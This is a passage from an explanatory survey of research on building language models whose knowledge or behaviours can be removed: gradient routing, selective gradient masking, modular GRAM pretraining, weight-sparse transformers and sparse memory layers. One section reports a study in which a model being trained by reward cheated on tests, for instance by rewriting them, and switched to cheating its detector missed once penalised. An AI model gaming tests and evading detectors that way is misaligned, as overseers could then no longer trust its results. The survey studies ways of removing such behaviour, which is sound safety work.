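2. They added extra units to some of the model's layers.
3. They trained the model from the beginning. On selected words in the labelled stories, the original units in those layers learned more slowly than usual, or even in reverse, while the extra units learned normally.
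4. They deleted the extra units, then briefly fine-tuned the model on the other stories to repair the damage.

An alternative to routing is filtering, which leaves the labelled stories out of the training data. When every tree story had a label, removal was more durable with filtering than with routing. Once the researchers had allowed for the general damage that routing did, routing was only about as durable as a standard method of unlearning after training. But when some of the tree stories had no label, routing removed more than filtering did. Routing also worsened performance on other stories, and the effect grew with the amount of text routed.

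Cloud and colleagues explain the advantage by an effect they call absorption. Once labelled stories have shaped the extra units, those units also help to predict unlabelled stories about trees. This reduces the error on the unlabelled stories, so training on them changes the rest of the network less. A similar effect appeared in another experiment, when they routed only the word "California" to a single entry in the list of numbers that passes between layers of a model with 303 million weights. After training, the words most closely associated with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento".

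The largest test used a model with 700 million weights and routed 20 words related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine", to 80 units in each of eight layers. Deleting those units raised the model's prediction error by 1.69 on a set of biology texts and by 1.94 on ordinary text, so the deletion itself was not selective. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on ordinary text for 32 steps and retrained it on two of the biology texts. Afterward, the error was 0.18 above its original level on biology but only 0.03 above it on ordinary text. The biology figure hardly changed when they left out the 20 routed words, which suggests the model had lost more than those words.

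### Selective gradient masking

Cloud and colleagues block gradients at the outputs of chosen units, which also alters the gradients that reach earlier layers. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, instead compute every gradient as usual and then discard the ones for weights that an example should not change. They call this selective gradient masking. Each text goes into one of three groups:

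| Text | Weights used for the prediction | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as the subject to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
| Labelled as something else | All except the reserved weights | All except the reserved weights |
| No label | All | All |

The second row prepares the network for the deletion, because it trains the other weights to work alone.

To test how well the method tolerates missing labels, Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on stories in English and Spanish, then removed the Spanish. They measured leakage, the share of the unlabelled Spanish text that still had an effect after the deletion. In one run, the model saw 144 million tokens of unlabelled Spanish, a fifth of all the Spanish text. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was

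965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%

Filtering has a leakage of 100% by this definition, because any text the filter misses has its full effect. Leakage in the 64-million-weight model stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish had no label. It was higher in smaller models, the smallest of which had eight million weights. This trend is encouraging, but all the networks tested were very small.

A more realistic experiment removed knowledge of biology from a model with 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia. An automatic classifier labelled whole articles, so some biology remained in articles about medicine or chemistry. In each layer, the researchers reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units for biology. The table gives the side effects as the share of training compute that an ordinary model could lose and still perform as well as the edited one. Negative numbers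 are improvements.

| Method | Loss on medicine, chemistry and environment | Loss on culture, geography and history | Fine-tuning steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out biology | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Filter out biology and related subjects | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Filtering improved general knowledge because the model trained on other articles in the time saved. Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than either filter and preserved related subjects better than the stricter filter, but its 38% loss on those subjects is still large.

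The model was also slow to relearn the knowledge. It needed about 92 million tokens of biology text, roughly two-thirds of the amount in the whole training set. After RMU, a method of unlearning after training, relearning took 13 million tokens and 50 steps. The masked model relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker in general. When Shilov and colleagues compared models of equal general ability, masking resisted relearning about as well as the filter that removed only biology.

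### Removable subjects in larger models

Masking prepares one subject for removal. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, prepared several, so that a developer could give different users different versions of one model. Their method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject beside the main MLP layer:

output = main(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

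where h is the layer's input and each m is 1 to include a module or 0 to remove it. Text about a subject always updates that subject's module and only sometimes updates the rest of the network. With four modules, a developer can choose among 16 combinations after a single training run.

Roland and colleagues trained a model with 800 million weights on general text, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. They scored versions of the model on how well they predict text about each subject. A score of 1 matches an ordinary model trained on everything, and 0.6 matches that model after 60% of its training. Even a model not trained on a subject scores well above zero, because general text shares much of the same language.

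With complete labels, GRAM nearly matched separate models trained on filtered text, using a fifth of the training compute. A simpler approach did too: training a model only on general text, then adding a small low-rank module (LoRA) for each subject. The case for routing is stronger when labels are missing. With half the labels gone, removed subjects scored 0.60 under GRAM and 0.85 under both alternatives. GRAM's modules also worked together without losing performance, while multiple LoRA modules generally interfered with one another.

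The same pattern held from 50 million to five billion weights, and scores on removed subjects fell as models grew. Larger models also resisted relearning better, but the researchers used about half a million tokens for that test at every model size, which is a weaker attack on a larger model. They made only one run each at two billion and five billion weights. The larger run scored unexpectedly high on virology, the subject it was meant to keep, and they attribute this to the run's settings.

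Routing can also isolate a behaviour. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies models that are rewarded for passing a test and can cheat, for instance by rewriting it. In the main experiment, a model with eight billion weights solved arithmetic puzzles, and a detector caught only one of three ways to cheat. When the researchers penalised the cheating it caught, the model switched to another way and cheated on about 26% of attempts.

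The researchers then added two sets of units to the model and routed updates from detected cheating to only one of them. Deleting that set after training reduced all forms of cheating to nearly zero, and the model still solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training. The routing was necessary to remove the cheating, since a control model in which both sets learned from every attempt still cheated on about 22% of attempts after the deletion.

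Ward and colleagues also describe ways the method can fail. Useful skills can end up in the deleted units, and undetected cheating can survive if it differs too much from the kind the detector catches. If the model starts cheating on every attempt during training, it produces no honest solutions to reward. The team also tested a model with 32 billion weights, but with a different kind of training and only one run per method. Alex Cloud is an author of all four routing studies, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be.

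### Networks with most weights at zero

Routing separates only the subjects the designer has labelled. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to make a whole network easier to read. After each training step, they kept the largest weights in every matrix and set the rest to zero, keeping fewer as training went on. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each unit then has few connections, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many units.

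Researchers at the AI company OpenAI trained the models to predict Python code. They gave the models 20 simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest set of units and connections that could do the task with every other unit held at its average activity. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

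Holding everything outside the circuit fixed shows that the circuit is sufficient for the task. Gao and colleagues also disabled only the circuit and left the rest of the network unchanged. Performance on the task fell sharply, so the network had no good substitute elsewhere. Many localisation studies do not include both tests.

The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections and 12 nodes, which include units and the places where they read and write. In the first MLP layer, one unit detects a quotation mark and another detects whether it is single or double. A later attention head finds the opening mark and copies its type to the point where the closing mark should go.

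The researchers used a circuit for closing nested lists to predict a mistake. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging a signal over all the preceding text, so a very long list should dilute the signal and produce the wrong bracket. The full model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability.

An editor could look at such a circuit and choose a connection to change. Gao and colleagues did not test this directly. They disabled units and altered activity, but did not write new weights. Even in the quotation-mark circuit, the four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine. Changing a whole component could therefore affect other behaviour, while changing a single connection might not. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial share of the non-zero weights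 in such models can be explained one at a time, unlike those in ordinary models. One weight in an ordinary model can take part in many circuits, and sparse training is meant to reduce this overlap. But the finding does not cover every non-zero weight, so an editor would still have to check for side effects.

The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models, and have not found a way to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They also trained sparse models to mirror ordinary ones. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model's activity, the ordinary model became more likely to produce the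 other mark. This might help people find places to edit in ordinary networks, but the result is preliminary, and the intervention temporarily changed the model's activity without editing its weights.

### Memory layers that change a few slots at a time

A memory layer replaces an MLP layer with a large table of slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both learned in training. For each token, the layer finds the slots whose keys best match its input and returns a weighted mixture of their values. This resembles ROME's view of a matrix as a memory, except that a memory layer doesn't use most of its slots for any given token.

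Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, used a model with 1.3 billion weights and put a million slots in the middle one of its 22 layers. To teach it a fact, they write several paraphrases and record which slots the model reads. Some of those slots serve general purposes such as grammar, and changing them would do wide damage. The researchers therefore give each slot a score:

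score = (share of reads for this fact) × log[(N + 1) / (n + 1)]

where N is the number of batches of ordinary text in a reference sample (1,000 here) and n is the number of those batches that use the slot. Suppose one slot receives 2% of the reads but also appears in all 1,000 reference batches. The logarithm is then zero, and so is its score. Another slot receives only 1% of the reads but appears in just nine reference batches. Its score is 0.01 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.046, so it is a better place for the new fact. Training then changes the 500 highest-scoring slots and leaves everything else as it was.

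The researchers taught the model 1,000 facts, one after another, and measured how far its score fell on a separate set of general questions. The score fell by 89% with ordinary fine-tuning, by 71% with LoRA, and by 11% with sparse memory updates, which taught the new facts at least as well. Choosing slots only by how often the model read them caused more forgetting. Sparse memory updates also did better than the other two methods when the model learned from passages of Wikipedia, although each passage needed 10,000 slots.

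Part of the gap comes from the training algorithm. Lin and colleagues used a simpler algorithm for the memory than for the other methods, because it reduced forgetting further. Sparse updates still did better when all the methods used the same standard algorithm. With the simpler algorithm, ordinary fine-tuning caused less forgetting but also produced less learning.

This design avoids a major problem with routing, since nobody has to know before training which facts will change. But replacing an old fact is harder than learning a new one, because the other 21 layers keep their ordinary MLP weights and may still supply the outdated answer after the memory has changed. The tests also measured whether the model could recall the new facts, not whether it drew the right conclusions from them. And if every fact needs 500 slots, 1,000 facts could change up to half the table, so a much longer sequence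 of facts would have to reuse slots. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that are already trained, so developers would not have to train a new model to use the method. It again finds much less forgetting than with full fine-tuning.

### What the designer has to know in advance

Reserved weights are better suited to broad subjects than to individual facts. A developer can foresee that virology might be dangerous and reserve weights for it, but can't do this for every company that may change its chief executive. Roland and colleagues separated up to 20 topics in a small model trained on stories, but a general model may need thousands of unrelated corrections. Ward and colleagues add removable units to a finished model, which gives designers more time to decide what to isolate, though they must still decide before the behaviour develops.

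Even a well-chosen subject may overlap with knowledge the model should keep. Much of what a model needs to know to help make a vaccine also bears on biological weapons, and no arrangement of weights can remove that knowledge for one use and keep it for the other. This overlap may partly explain the losses in medicine and chemistry in the Wikipedia experiment, since even filtering out only biology did some harm. A user could also put the missing information in a prompt, and Shilov and colleagues expect their method to offer little protection against that.

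Later training could also weaken the separation. Roland and colleagues tested their models right after the original training, and they do not know whether the further training that turns such a model into an assistant would strengthen or weaken it.

All these experiments used artificial networks in software, where a program can block any update to any weight. It is unclear from them whether anyone has built a physical or living network with removable parts for the same purpose. An operator could disconnect one of the separate cultures in HIVE, the system of linked CL1 units, but this would remove a chosen skill only if no other culture had learned it. The operator would have to arrange that during training.
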